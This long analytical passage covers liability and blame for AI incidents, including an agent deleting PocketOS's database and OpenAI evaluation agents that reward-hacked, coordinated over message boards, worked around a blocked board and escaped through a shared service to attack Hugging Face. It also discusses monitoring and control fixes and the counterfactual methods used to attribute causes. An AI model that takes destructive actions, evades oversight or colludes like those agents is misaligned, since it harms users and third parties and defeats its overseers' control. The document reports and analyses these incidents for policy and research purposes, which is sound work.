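Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. Roll Call reports that Republican senators at the September hearing warned against falling behind China. The sponsors reply, in a summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, that the bill does not prescribe how companies develop their systems.

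That reply works better against a complaint about regulation than one about cost, because a developer liable without fault has to pay even after taking every sensible precaution. In the example, the developer would still owe $1.2 million a year after both sides had made their fixes, and would probably raise its price by about $1,200 per deployer. But most of that increase would replace losses the deployers would otherwise have borne themselves. The extra costs are legal fees and awards that are hard to predict, such as those for distress, and these could discourage small developers in particular.

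Supporters such as the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, put more weight on fairness. In *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*, the group argues that AI companies should be held accountable, and cites parents whose children died after chatbots manipulated them. The argument for developer liability is strong in these cases because a consumer chatbot's developer usually runs the product too, and the child can't fix the product.

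Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to deal with. Users can remove a model's safety restrictions, and the developer can't see how they use it or force them to install a fix. Once the weights are public, deployers may be the only ones who can prevent harm, but developers still decide beforehand what to train a model to do and whether to release it. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they help defenders and increase transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks they are more likely to do the opposite. Liability is less drastic than a ban, but it could have a similar effect if developers had to pay for all the harm that strangers did with their models.

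The AI LEAD Act would protect developers less than it appears to. They would not be strictly liable (liable even without fault) for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but a modification counts as substantial only if the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate it. Developers of open-weight models know that some people will remove the safeguards, so a court could decide that they anticipated it. The bill would be fairer if liability depended instead on whether the developer could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost before release.

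The same bill could be hard on small deployers. If a local business used an open-weight model from a foreign developer that American courts couldn't reach, the business might have to pay for a defect it had no way to find. Foreign developers would have to appoint a representative in the United States to receive legal papers, but this would not guarantee that they paid. The best defence of the rule is that somebody has to bear the loss, and the deployer chose the model while the injured person did not. The rule would also encourage deployers to choose developers that can pay, which would favour large companies over new ones. Compulsory insurance for developers could protect claimants without making small businesses judge their suppliers' finances.

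Developers also object to being held liable for uses they could not have foreseen. The AI LEAD Act partly reflects this objection, since its rule on dangerous defects covers only uses and misuses that are "reasonably foreseeable". But whether an event counts as foreseeable depends on how precisely a court describes it. Hardly anyone could have predicted that a coding agent would delete PocketOS's database with a key meant for managing web domains, but any developer could predict that an agent with access to files would sometimes find a key and misuse it. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so this defence weakens each time a similar incident becomes public.

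## How the named cause affects which fixes are made and paid for

Liability rules give companies a reason to pay for fixes, but a lawsuit can take years, and companies usually decide what to change within weeks of an incident. By then somebody has often named a cause. Calling it "user error" suggests user training, narrower permissions and more review, mostly at the deployer's expense. "Misalignment" suggests research and changes in how the developer trains its models, and "operational failure" suggests clearer duties for managers and oversight by outsiders. Amazon's and OpenAI's responses to their incidents only partly follow this pattern.

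### What Amazon changed after blaming a user

When Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to a user with a misconfigured role, it also announced "numerous safeguards", but its statement included only one example, mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder also reports staff training. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer. It is also unclear whether a colleague now reviews each change or only the decision to grant access. Only a review of each change would reliably catch a bad deletion by someone with authorized access.

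Of Amazon's new safeguards, training fits the diagnosis of user error, but peer review suggests a problem with the process. The Financial Times reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that those engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. The Decoder thinks the safeguards fit poorly with the claim of user error. That is a little unfair, because a company can sensibly guard against its users' mistakes. The safeguards show that Amazon could have made the outage less likely, which is compatible with its explanation.

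Amazon did not announce any change to Kiro itself. Peer review inside AWS protects AWS, but Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies. If the agent tends to delete environments that it could repair, those customers are no safer than before.

The reported remedy for the March outages is harder to reconcile with Amazon's explanation. Amazon said that its systems had let an engineer's mistake spread too far and that the cause was unrelated to AI. The matching fix would be to limit how far any mistake can spread. But according to Tessl, a software company that follows AI coding tools, the remedy was to have senior engineers review AI-assisted changes before they reach production. This suggests that someone at Amazon thought those changes carried extra risk, though the company may have been acting only on a suspicion. Senior engineers' time is expensive, so the rule also offsets some of what Amazon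 saves by having AI write code.

### OpenAI's four-part plan

OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face attack mainly on misalignment. In its technical report, OpenAI set out a plan with four parts, and it added some details in the accompanying summary:

| Part | Main commitments | Cause it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Restrict internet access; run risky code in isolated virtual machines behind two layers of network controls; isolate, restrict or replace shared services; use OpenAI's own models to test the defences; add sensors and tripwires | Agents escaped through a shared service |
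| Monitoring | Extend automated reading of models' reasoning to training and tests of frontier models; aim to notify staff within 30 minutes; page them at any hour for the worst alerts; build tools to halt whole groups of tests | Existing monitors did not cover these tests |
| Alignment | Add safety material to early training; discourage cheating and unsafe acts in later training; reward agents for stopping when a task is broken; teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions; set thresholds for intervening in a training run; audit models used only internally | Reward hacking, persistence, unauthorised communication and goals adopted from other agents |
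| Incident response | Set triggers for escalation by severity; name the teams that must respond; settle who can stop a run, notify outsiders or approve a restart | Staff did not escalate early warnings |

Three of the four parts deal with the systems and people around the model, so the plan is broader than the diagnosis. The rules for staff resemble those that would usually follow an operational failure. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, responders had confirmed that agents were using a message board, but on-call staff still advised that the run could continue. The new rule would have required them to pause it if the alert had counted as among the most severe. In August, OpenAI was still developing the framework for rating severity, although it listed it under "Changes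 made".

The plan does less to fix the test itself. OpenAI found that impossible tasks and very long runs had contributed to the attack. It promises to train agents to stop safely when a task is broken, but not to remove such tasks from its tests or limit how long agents can work on them. It had switched ExploitGym off, which prevents an immediate repeat, but the next difficult benchmark could have the same fault. OpenAI says it is hard to make sure every problem is solvable at the scale of its training. That is a fair reason to train agents to give up, but a weaker excuse for using a benchmark whose creators had warned about impossible tasks.

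Changing the harness may also work better than one would expect from a diagnosis of misalignment. OpenAI reports that the ChatGPT harness and system prompt could make attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100 times rarer, and gives no comparable figure for any of its planned changes to training. OpenAI has a reason not to rely on the harness, since it runs some tests without these safeguards, and a model that behaves well only under one set of instructions may misbehave under another. But prompts deserve more attention than OpenAI's plan gives them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents, so most outsiders can't judge whether better instructions might have helped.

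The plan's largest omission is outside oversight. OpenAI says that an internal group of safety leaders and a committee of its foundation's board reviewed its response, but the plan doesn't commit to independent audits or to reporting future incidents to a government. IAPS recommends a common standard for reporting risks from internal models. It would also require developers to make a documented safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use, before high-stakes deployments. As a backup, it proposes minimum amounts of computing power for defensive research, so a view about the cause would directly determine spending on that research.

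METR wants independent researchers to check whether a company's planned fixes address the root causes of an incident. The Decoder reports that this could involve rerunning the models and removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR had already documented 44 cases, across several developers, in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. OpenAI's plan might reduce such behaviour in its own models, but only such a test would show that the plan caused the reduction.

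Some legislators proposed a remedy before anyone had published a full account of the causes. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack and a month before the company published its technical report. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. Having the means doesn't help if staff choose not to use them, and OpenAI's staff could apparently have stopped the evaluation on 27 June but thought it unnecessary. The bill is more relevant to the later shutdown, because one version of the model was still running until 29 July.

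### Wording in news about traffic crashes

The clearest experiments on how an incident report's wording affects blame are about road crashes. Goddard and colleagues (2019) gave American readers one of three versions of a news story about a driver hitting a pedestrian. The first used standard phrasing, the second made the driver the subject of the sentences and replaced "accident" with "crash", and the third added crash statistics and a description of the road. Readers of the standard story tended to blame the pedestrian, while readers of the driver-focused story were much less likely to (summarised in Hannigan 2021, *Research: News coverage affects perceived blame in traffic crashes*). The added context shifted blame from the pedestrian to the road and made readers more likely to support lower speed limits and safer street design.

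Von Schneidemesser and Caviola (2025), in *Language Matters*, repeated the experiment in Germany with 1,537 people. Each participant read one of three articles about a fatal crash and divided responsibility so that the shares added up to 100%:

| Version of the article | Driver | Pedestrian | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 43.5% | 48.9% | 7.5% |
| Driver as the subject | 48.1% | 44.4% | 7.5% |
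| Driver as the subject, with context | 54.8% | 33.2% | 12.0% |

Changing the wording alone reduced the pedestrian's share by 4.5 percentage points, or about 0.2 standard deviations, which is a small effect. Changing the wording and adding context reduced it by 15.7 points, or about 0.7 standard deviations. Some of that larger reduction may be a response to evidence, because the longer article also told readers that the street had no pedestrian crossing and that drivers there often broke the speed limit, and it left out the driver's excuse of having overlooked the pedestrian.

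Context had less effect on readers' preferred remedies than on whom they blamed. When it was added to the standard article, support for a campaign teaching pedestrians to cross safely fell from 52.5% to 47.6%, and support for more police checks rose from 65.4% to 70.9%. Support for redesigning the street rose from 66.9% to 72.6%, but this difference was not statistically significant, so von Schneidemesser and Caviola's conclusion that context increases support for structural measures is stronger than their data justify. The share of readers who would take away the driver's licence rose much more, from 29.8% to 49.0%. A fuller account of an incident may therefore make people more willing to punish someone without making them much more supportive of changing the surroundings.

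### Blame between an AI, its maker and its user

Critics of phrases like "the AI decided" worry that they shift responsibility from companies to machines. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of this. Most of the study's 815 participants read articles about language models or recommendation systems, some of which described the systems in human terms. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms. With both technologies combined, the results favoured little or no effect on any of the three rankings. Even a set of articles about catastrophic dangers, which made its readers less confident in safety testing, barely changed how they ranked users and developers. But none of the articles described a particular incident whose cause was in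 dispute, so the experiment doesn't show whether a headline about a "rogue agent" protects the company that made it from blame.

The facts included in an account have a clearer effect. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in the UK and the US to rate each party's causal role separately, from 0 to 100, in fictional cases where an AI hacked bank accounts. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the AI averaged 80 and the user 42. When the user ordered the hacking, the user averaged 82 and the AI 62.

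Carro and Lagnado then added a developer that had skipped security tests. Participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI. The AI's ratings hardly changed, while the user's fell. No version included a developer that had done everything right, so the developer's carelessness may partly explain the fall.

Another version split the AI into a language model, which planned the hack, and an "agentic tool", which carried it out. The tool scored 78 and the model 69. The user scored 25, compared with 51 among participants who read about a single AI system. Participants rated each party on its own scale, so they could rate the software higher without rating the user lower. A postmortem that describes the components in detail could therefore make the user look less responsible, even if it adds nothing about what the user did. In a case like PocketOS, people might also blame the harness that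 ran the command more than the model that proposed it.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) linked blame to who pays in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of unintended harm, including one in which an AI deleted business data. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI itself in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the deployer and the user.

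One participant had given 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The participant's new answer was 25%, 30% and 45%. Suppose the loss was $100,000 and each party paid only its own share:

| | Deployer takes over the AI's share | Participant's new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Victim bears | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Deployer pays | $55,000 | $30,000 |
| User pays | $35,000 | $45,000 |

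In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with some of its share. That figure includes people who scaled up everyone's percentage in proportion. In 27% of the answers, the victim or the user gained more than a proportional share, which is better evidence that jurors actively move the machine's fault away from the deployer. Some of those changes may be second thoughts, because no comparison group answered twice without hearing the rule about AI. Real jurors also deliberate together. Still, the result matters for California's AB 316, because a ban on blaming the AI doesn't guarantee that the deployer will be blamed instead.

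Nguyen, Xu and colleagues suggest holding people and companies jointly and severally liable when they carelessly deploy or use generative AI. That would help a victim when the user can't pay, but it would not restore the $15,000 that the participant moved to the victim.

### Drivers and the 94% claim

In a 2015 note, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration summarized investigations of 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007. For each crash, investigators recorded a single "critical reason", often the last failure in the chain of events. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, and to the vehicle and the environment in about 2% each. The agency cautioned that the critical reason was neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault, but American officials and companies developing self-driving cars often repeated that human error causes 94% of crashes.

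Allowing only one reason per crash hides the others. In a 1970s Indiana University study, investigators could record several causes for each crash. They identified human factors as probable causes in about 93% of crashes, environmental factors in about a third, and vehicle faults in about 13%. The figure for drivers is almost the same as when only one reason is allowed, but road engineers would learn from the Indiana study that they also had a lot to fix.

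Even when a driver makes the last mistake, the best fix may be to the road or the car. A narrower road slows drivers who would ignore a safety campaign, and an airbag protects those who crash anyway. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, objected that the 94% figure relieved everyone else of responsibility for safety, and the Department of Transportation removed it from its website. Who gets blamed can also depend on the street. In *People walking are often blamed for crashes*, Link (2024) describes research on four neighbourhoods in Columbus, Ohio, where pedestrians were more likely to be blamed for crossing fast roads with bus stops, even if there was little infrastructure for walking nearby. Drivers were blamed more often downtown, where crosswalks are more common.

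The figure also encouraged hopes that self-driving cars would prevent nearly all crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated in 2020 that they might prevent only about a third if they perceived the road better than people and never became drowsy or drunk, but otherwise drove like people. Drivers' behaviour still matters, as the success of seat-belt and drink-driving laws shows. But it is a mistake to infer from a driver's error that only the driver is worth changing, and the term "user error" encourages the same mistake about AI.

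### What insurers will cover

Because of insurance, a lot of money can depend on the cause named for an incident. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, using forms from Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the industry. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI.

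When an agent deletes a database and the company's insurance policy has a narrow AI exclusion, the company has a reason to blame a careless employee, and the insurer has a reason to blame the agent. This dispute would matter less under the absolute exclusion, since a claim can arise from the use of AI even if an employee made the main mistake.

The incentives can reverse when a policy covers AI failures specifically. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered such cover since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies through Lloyd's of London that cover losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. A customer claiming under such a policy would want to show that the model failed, rather than its own staff.

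These insurers also ask for evidence before anything goes wrong. Armilla assesses a model before covering it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, ties insurance to audits and tests against its own standard for AI agents. The scheme by Leung and colleagues also favours deployers with enforced limits and good records. If insurers charged less for such controls, deployers would have a reason to pay for them before anyone had to decide who was at fault for an incident. But insurers need to know which failures caused past losses to set those prices well, and the public databases rarely show that.

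### From a cause to a budget

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and put more computing power into monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI wrote that this work had come at "significant cost" but gave no total or breakdown. Amazon published no cost figures for its safeguards either.

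It is also hard to tell how much of OpenAI's spending the incident caused. OpenAI gave the capabilities of its forthcoming Astra model as a separate reason for strengthening its safeguards, and said that many of its alignment methods had been in development well before July. Describing the incident as misalignment may have helped alignment teams get staff and computing power, but the company's disclosures don't show that those teams would have received less if the incident had been described differently.

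Other funders were paying for alignment research long before the attack. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in early 2025, and the UK's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million alignment fund that July. In road safety, too, the funding came first. Congress created a $5 billion programme for safer streets in November 2021, two months before the Department of Transportation dropped the 94% figure, so the department's change of language cannot explain the funding.

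The experiments show that an account of an incident can change whom people blame and, to a lesser extent, which remedies they prefer. It is reasonable to infer that the same thing happens when executives, grantmakers or legislators set budgets, but the participants were members of the public who were not spending real money. A better test would compare what companies spent on training, security, management and research before and after many incidents, and check whether the changes depended on the official cause or only on the size of the loss.

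## Counterfactual tests and shares of causal responsibility

Wording and context can change whom people blame for the same event, so it would help to have a test of causation that gives the same answer whoever applies it. Most candidates are counterfactual, meaning they compare what happened with what would have happened if something had been different. These tests are good at showing whether a factor mattered but much worse at dividing responsibility for a harm into shares.

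### Where the but-for test fails

Under the but-for test, a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Several factors often meet this test at once, as they did at PocketOS. A more serious problem is that sometimes no factor meets it. Suppose two agents send valid requests to delete the same volume at the same moment. If either request had been missing, the other would still have destroyed the data, so neither is a but-for cause. The Hugging Face break-in was somewhat similar, because about 700 agents joined the attack and removing a typical one would probably have changed nothing.

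The but-for test can also miss a cause when something else would have done the same harm later. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl discuss a standard legal example in which two fires advance on a house and fire A gets there first. Fire A fails the test because fire B would have burned the house down anyway, but most people (and many juries) would call fire A the cause.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

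Halpern and Pearl, both computer scientists, keep the counterfactual idea but let the analyst apply it in changed circumstances. The analyst first builds a causal model, which is a list of variables, such as whether someone lit each fire, with rules for how some of them determine others. A factor is then an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

1. The factor and the harm both occurred.
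2. In some set of circumstances, which may differ from the real ones, the harm depends on the factor.
3. The factor includes nothing superfluous. Lighting a fire can be a cause, but lighting a fire while whistling can't.

Fire A meets the second condition because, if nobody had lit fire B, whether the house burned would depend on fire A. But by the same reasoning, fire B would also be a cause, even though it arrived after the house had burned down. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a restriction, roughly that the changed circumstances must not interfere with the process that actually produced the harm. Fire B never actually reached a standing house. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes fire A, the house survives even though fire B is burning, so fire B is not a cause. The two simultaneous deletion requests both count as causes because neither arrived too late to have an effect.

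Halpern and Pearl accept that a factor may be a cause in one causal model but not in another that closely resembles it. They regard this as a strength because it shifts the argument to which model describes the world better. Disagreements about AI incidents are often about this choice of model. An analyst who treats Railway's instant deletion as part of the background will never find that it was a cause, however carefully they apply the definition.

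*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement of the counterfactual test that also considers what is normal, since this affects what people call a cause. After a forest fire, they mention the match and not the oxygen. With coding agents, people may disagree about what is normal. Someone who expects an API to carry out requests immediately will see the agent's strange request as the cause, while someone who expects agents to make strange requests will point to the platform's lack of a delay before carrying them out.

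### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this definition into a number. Let *k* be the fewest other changes needed before the outcome depends on the factor. Then

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + *k*)

and anything that isn't a cause scores 0. Their main example is a vote among 11 people. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters was decisive, because one switched vote would have reversed the result. So *k* is 0 and each supporter scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6.

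These scores don't have to add up to 1, so they aren't shares of responsibility. The six winning voters' scores in the close election add up to 6. At PocketOS, the model, the harness, the token and the platform were each necessary, so each scores 1. The formula therefore can't support a claim that the model was, say, 40% responsible, but it does show that none of the companies could excuse its own part by pointing to someone else's mistake.

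Scores fall when several factors could each have caused the outcome alone. The two agents that send simultaneous deletion requests score 1/2 each. If any one of the 700 agents could have broken into Hugging Face alone, each would score 1/700, while OpenAI's decision to resume the evaluations would still score 1. The real agents weren't interchangeable, since some found weaknesses that others then used, but investigators would still learn more from studying the decision than from working out which agent contributed most.

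Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the score to measure how well a system tolerates faults. Suppose PocketOS's agent had stopped to ask, the harness had required approval, the token had covered only web domains and Railway had imposed a delay. If any one of these safeguards alone would have saved the data, each scores 1/4 for the data's survival. A lower score means the system tolerates faults better. Here the data would survive the loss of any three safeguards, whereas a safeguard that scores 1 is the only thing preventing a disaster.

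In an experiment described in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanations, Chockler and Halpern's score also predicted people's judgements of responsibility within groups better than a simple counterfactual test did. The experiment tested how people judge responsibility, so it doesn't establish who ought to pay for an incident.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The one with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Likewise, a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing about a fatal side effect can have a responsibility of 1 and no blame.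 A lawyer might reply that the doctor should have known about the side effect, and using that knowledge in the calculation makes the degree of blame much higher.

Crane's defence, that he did not know what the token could do, resembles the doctor's. OpenAI's staff could say something similar about the message board they saw in June. Even a perfect causal model would not settle either dispute.

### Replaying the failure

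All these definitions require knowing what would have happened otherwise. Engineers have to calculate this after a bridge collapse, but a company can often rerun an AI task, changing only the model or only the harness. Amazon could have checked its claim that AI's role in the Kiro outage was a coincidence by restoring a copy of the environment, giving Kiro the same job 100 times and counting the deletions. It could then have repeated the test with a different model.

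Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody should blame an agent's failure on something earlier in its run without executing a counterfactual test or using a method that such tests have validated. Researchers rarely run these tests. Two language models reviewed 41 papers on agent failures for the study. One found a single paper that restored a working intermediate state and let the same agent continue, and the other found three.

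Restoring a state exactly is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, made copies with identical digital fingerprints and let the copies continue. When the tools failed 5% of the time, the copies departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states. When the tools failed 20% of the time, the copies departed from it in 20 states. The copies of each state always agreed with one another, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have thought the replay was exact. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when tools failed, and restoring it removed every difference. The test used no AI model and the final results never changed, so it doesn't show how often a bad replay would mislead anyone.

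Models also behave differently from one run to the next, even from the same starting point. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that rerunning the same model in the same harness typically changed the result on 13% of a set of hard tasks. Changing the harness also changed the result on 13%, while changing the model changed it on 26%. An investigator who swaps the harness once and sees the agent succeed may therefore blame the old harness for a difference that was due to chance. Investigators need to run every version many times and compare the success rates.

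Other experiments suggest that the harness matters more than this, but that its effect depends on the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, crossed four harnesses with four main models on six sets of tasks and collected 52,168 runs in all, including some extra tests. The ranking of the harnesses changed with both the model and the task. To find pairs that work unusually well or badly together, they calculate an "interaction residual":

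residual = pair's result − model's average − harness's average + overall average

Suppose a model properly completes 80% of its runs on average, a harness 70%, and all pairs together 75%. The predicted rate for this model and harness together is 80 + 70 − 75 = 75%. If the pair completes only 60%, the residual is −15 points, and attributing those points to the model or the harness alone would be wrong. In the study, these residuals changed sign between sets of tasks, so a pair that did badly on one kind of work could do well on another.

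Safety tests show the same dependence. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in the same harness and both passed 97.2% of tasks that measured ordinary competence. The success rates of attacks against them differed by 39.3 percentage points, which suggests that the models caused the difference. But *HarnessRisk* (2026) reports that changing the harness could make attacks on the same model more than four times as successful, and that the safest model in one harness was not the safest in another.

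These results are compatible with the 13% figure, because a harness can change how an agent fails without changing how often. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), for example, the model GLM acted too early in 66% of cases in one harness. In another, it acted too early in 29% and failed to act in 37%. The total failure rate is about the same, but an agent that deletes files too early can do far more damage than one that does nothing.

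A harness can also hide what a model can do. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes a pair of runs in which a command froze. One harness stopped the command and notified the model, which recovered, partly by luck. The other harness kept waiting, so the same model received no sign that anything was wrong. Its failure in that harness isn't evidence that it could not have recovered.

### OpenAI's hundredfold drop

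The drop of more than 100-fold in a model's tendency to attack infrastructure comes from what OpenAI calls "preliminary experiments". These compared a production harness and system prompt with the lightweight, generic prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. Its technical report refers to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

This is a real counterfactual test, because OpenAI changed the setup and ran the model again. It shows the tendency depended heavily on the setup, at least in whichever model OpenAI tested. If the July agents would have responded the same way, most of those that attacked would not have done so with the production harness and prompt. The missing protections would then be a but-for cause of most individual attacks.

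To show that the model was sound, OpenAI would have had to test an older or differently trained model in the lightweight setup and find that it attacked about as often. OpenAI reported no such comparison. If the other model had rarely attacked, the new model's training would also have been a but-for cause of the attacks.

OpenAI changed the harness and the system prompt together, so the improvement might come from a few sentences of instructions or from the software. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which compares six models answering directly and through three kinds of harness, has the same problem and attributes its causal estimates to each harness and its prompts together. OpenAI also doesn't report the underlying rates, the number of runs, or the model's name. It stopped running the main research model on 25 July, so its experiments may not have included the model that led the attack.

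A lower rate per agent may not protect anyone from a large group of agents. Suppose half of all agents would attack in the lightweight setup and 0.5% in the production setup. Among 1,200 agents acting independently, the expected number of attackers falls from 600 to six, but the chance that at least one attacks is still

1 − 0.995¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%

The real agents were not independent. Fewer attackers would have sent fewer messages encouraging others to join, so the true reduction could have been larger. But one agent that got in could have shared its method with the rest, which would have made the reduction smaller.

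OpenAI also gave recordings of the incident to "auto-review", a system in which a second model checks actions that need extra permissions. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. This is weaker evidence than the harness experiment because none of the agents had to respond to a refusal. They might have given up, or they might have looked for a way around it, as they had when OpenAI blocked their first message board.

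### Dividing a joint effect

Even a complete set of replays may not give meaningful shares. Suppose a company tests two models in two harnesses and finds that the agent does harm at these rates:

| | Bare harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 10% | 0.1% |
| Old model | 0.2% | 0.01% |

The incident happened with the new model in the bare harness. Going back to the old model would cut the harm by 98%, from a rate of 10% to 0.2%. Keeping the new model and adding the full harness would cut it by 99%, to a rate of 0.1%. The deployer can therefore use this data to blame the model for 98% of the harm, while the model's developer can use it to blame the bare harness for 99%.

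The two changes reduce harm by 9.8 and 9.9 percentage points when made separately, which adds up to 19.7. Making both removes only 9.99 points, because nearly all the harm occurs only when the new model and the bare harness are combined. Adding the separate effects therefore counts most of the harm twice.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley developed in the 1950s for dividing the gains from cooperation, makes the shares add up. The company imagines making the changes one at a time, credits each with the reduction it brings at that point, and averages over all possible orders:

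| Order of changes | Credit to the model | Credit to the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model, then harness | 10 − 0.2 = 9.8 | 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19 |
| Harness, then model | 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09 | 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 |
| Average | 4.945 | 5.045 |
| Share of 9.99 points | 49.5% | 50.5% |

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among the steps of an agent's run. In a synthetic example with two interacting steps, the method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant step almost nothing. The shares totaled 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91. Shah tested the method only on synthetic examples.

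It would be a mistake for the company in the invented case to spend about equally on both fixes just because the shares are 49.5% and 50.5%. Suppose it runs the agent 10,000 times a year and each harmful run costs $1,000. The full harness costs $50,000 a year, and going back to the old model costs $300,000 a year in lost performance.

| Fix | Cost of fix | Harmful runs | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
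| Neither | $0 | 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Old model only | $300,000 | 20 | $20,000 | $320,000 |
| Full harness only | $50,000 | 10 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Both | $350,000 | 1 | $1,000 | $351,000 |

The company should buy only the harness. If the two prices were swapped, it should change only the model. If each harmful run cost $100,000, it should do both, because the total would be $450,000, compared with $1.05 million for the harness alone. The Shapley shares are the same in all three cases. They average a fix's value when it comes first with its value when it comes second, but the company always faces one situation or the other. Once it has the full harness, changing the model prevents only nine more harmful runs a year.

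The shares also depend on how the company lists the factors. Suppose it separates the harness into instructions and software checks. If either part alone would prevent nearly all the harm, the model, the instructions and the checks each get about a third, so the harness as a whole gets two-thirds. If the harness works only with both parts in place, the model gets about two-thirds and the harness one-third. Both cases fit the original table of harm rates. A jury's percentages have a similar weakness, since they depend on which parties are listed on the verdict form.

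### Finding the decisive mistake

Researchers are also trying to automate a narrower kind of attribution, in which a program identifies which agent in a failed team of AI agents made the decisive mistake and at which step. The Who&When benchmark (2025) made this a standard test. It contains 184 failed runs, each labeled with the agent and step at fault. Of these, 126 come from automatically generated teams and 58 from hand-built teams, whose runs are generally longer. Early results were poor. The step accuracy reported with the benchmark was 25.5% on one part and 8.8% on the other, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026).

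Accuracy has improved a lot since then, mostly because newer methods give the diagnosing model less to read or organise the material better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to draw a graph of what each step took from earlier ones, and another to trace the failure back through it. With Claude Opus 5, this method found the right step in 55.2% of the automatically generated runs, compared with 46.4% when the same model read the raw log. It found the right step in 29.3% of the runs from hand-built teams.

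DuoTrace, developed by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, does slightly better on both parts, with best results of 58.7% and 31.0%. It learns what successful runs look like and passes the most unusual fifth of the steps, with their neighbours, to another program for a verdict. However, an older method called FAMAS, which replays the task and looks for suspicious patterns across runs, scored 41.4% on the hand-built teams in the same comparison, a lead of six runs out of only 58.

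*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's internal activations instead of asking it for a verdict. It reports beating the strongest method in its own comparison by 5.65 points on the automatically generated runs and 9.19 on the hand-built ones. These tools are improving quickly, but a company that relied on DuoTrace or the influence graphs would still often fix the wrong step.

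Some of the apparent errors may come from faulty labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that experts can reasonably blame different steps for a failure because they have different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. *Who&When Pro* avoids this problem by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting one error, which gives 12,326 failures with a known cause. But real failures can have several causes, and an inserted error may be easier to find than a natural one.

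High scores can be misleading too. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time in their tests. Agents often fail by giving up, and people who label such runs tend to mark the end as the point of failure. When the researchers used replay to look for a step that had made success impossible, they found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In the other 530, the agent didn't finish the task even though no step had made success impossible.

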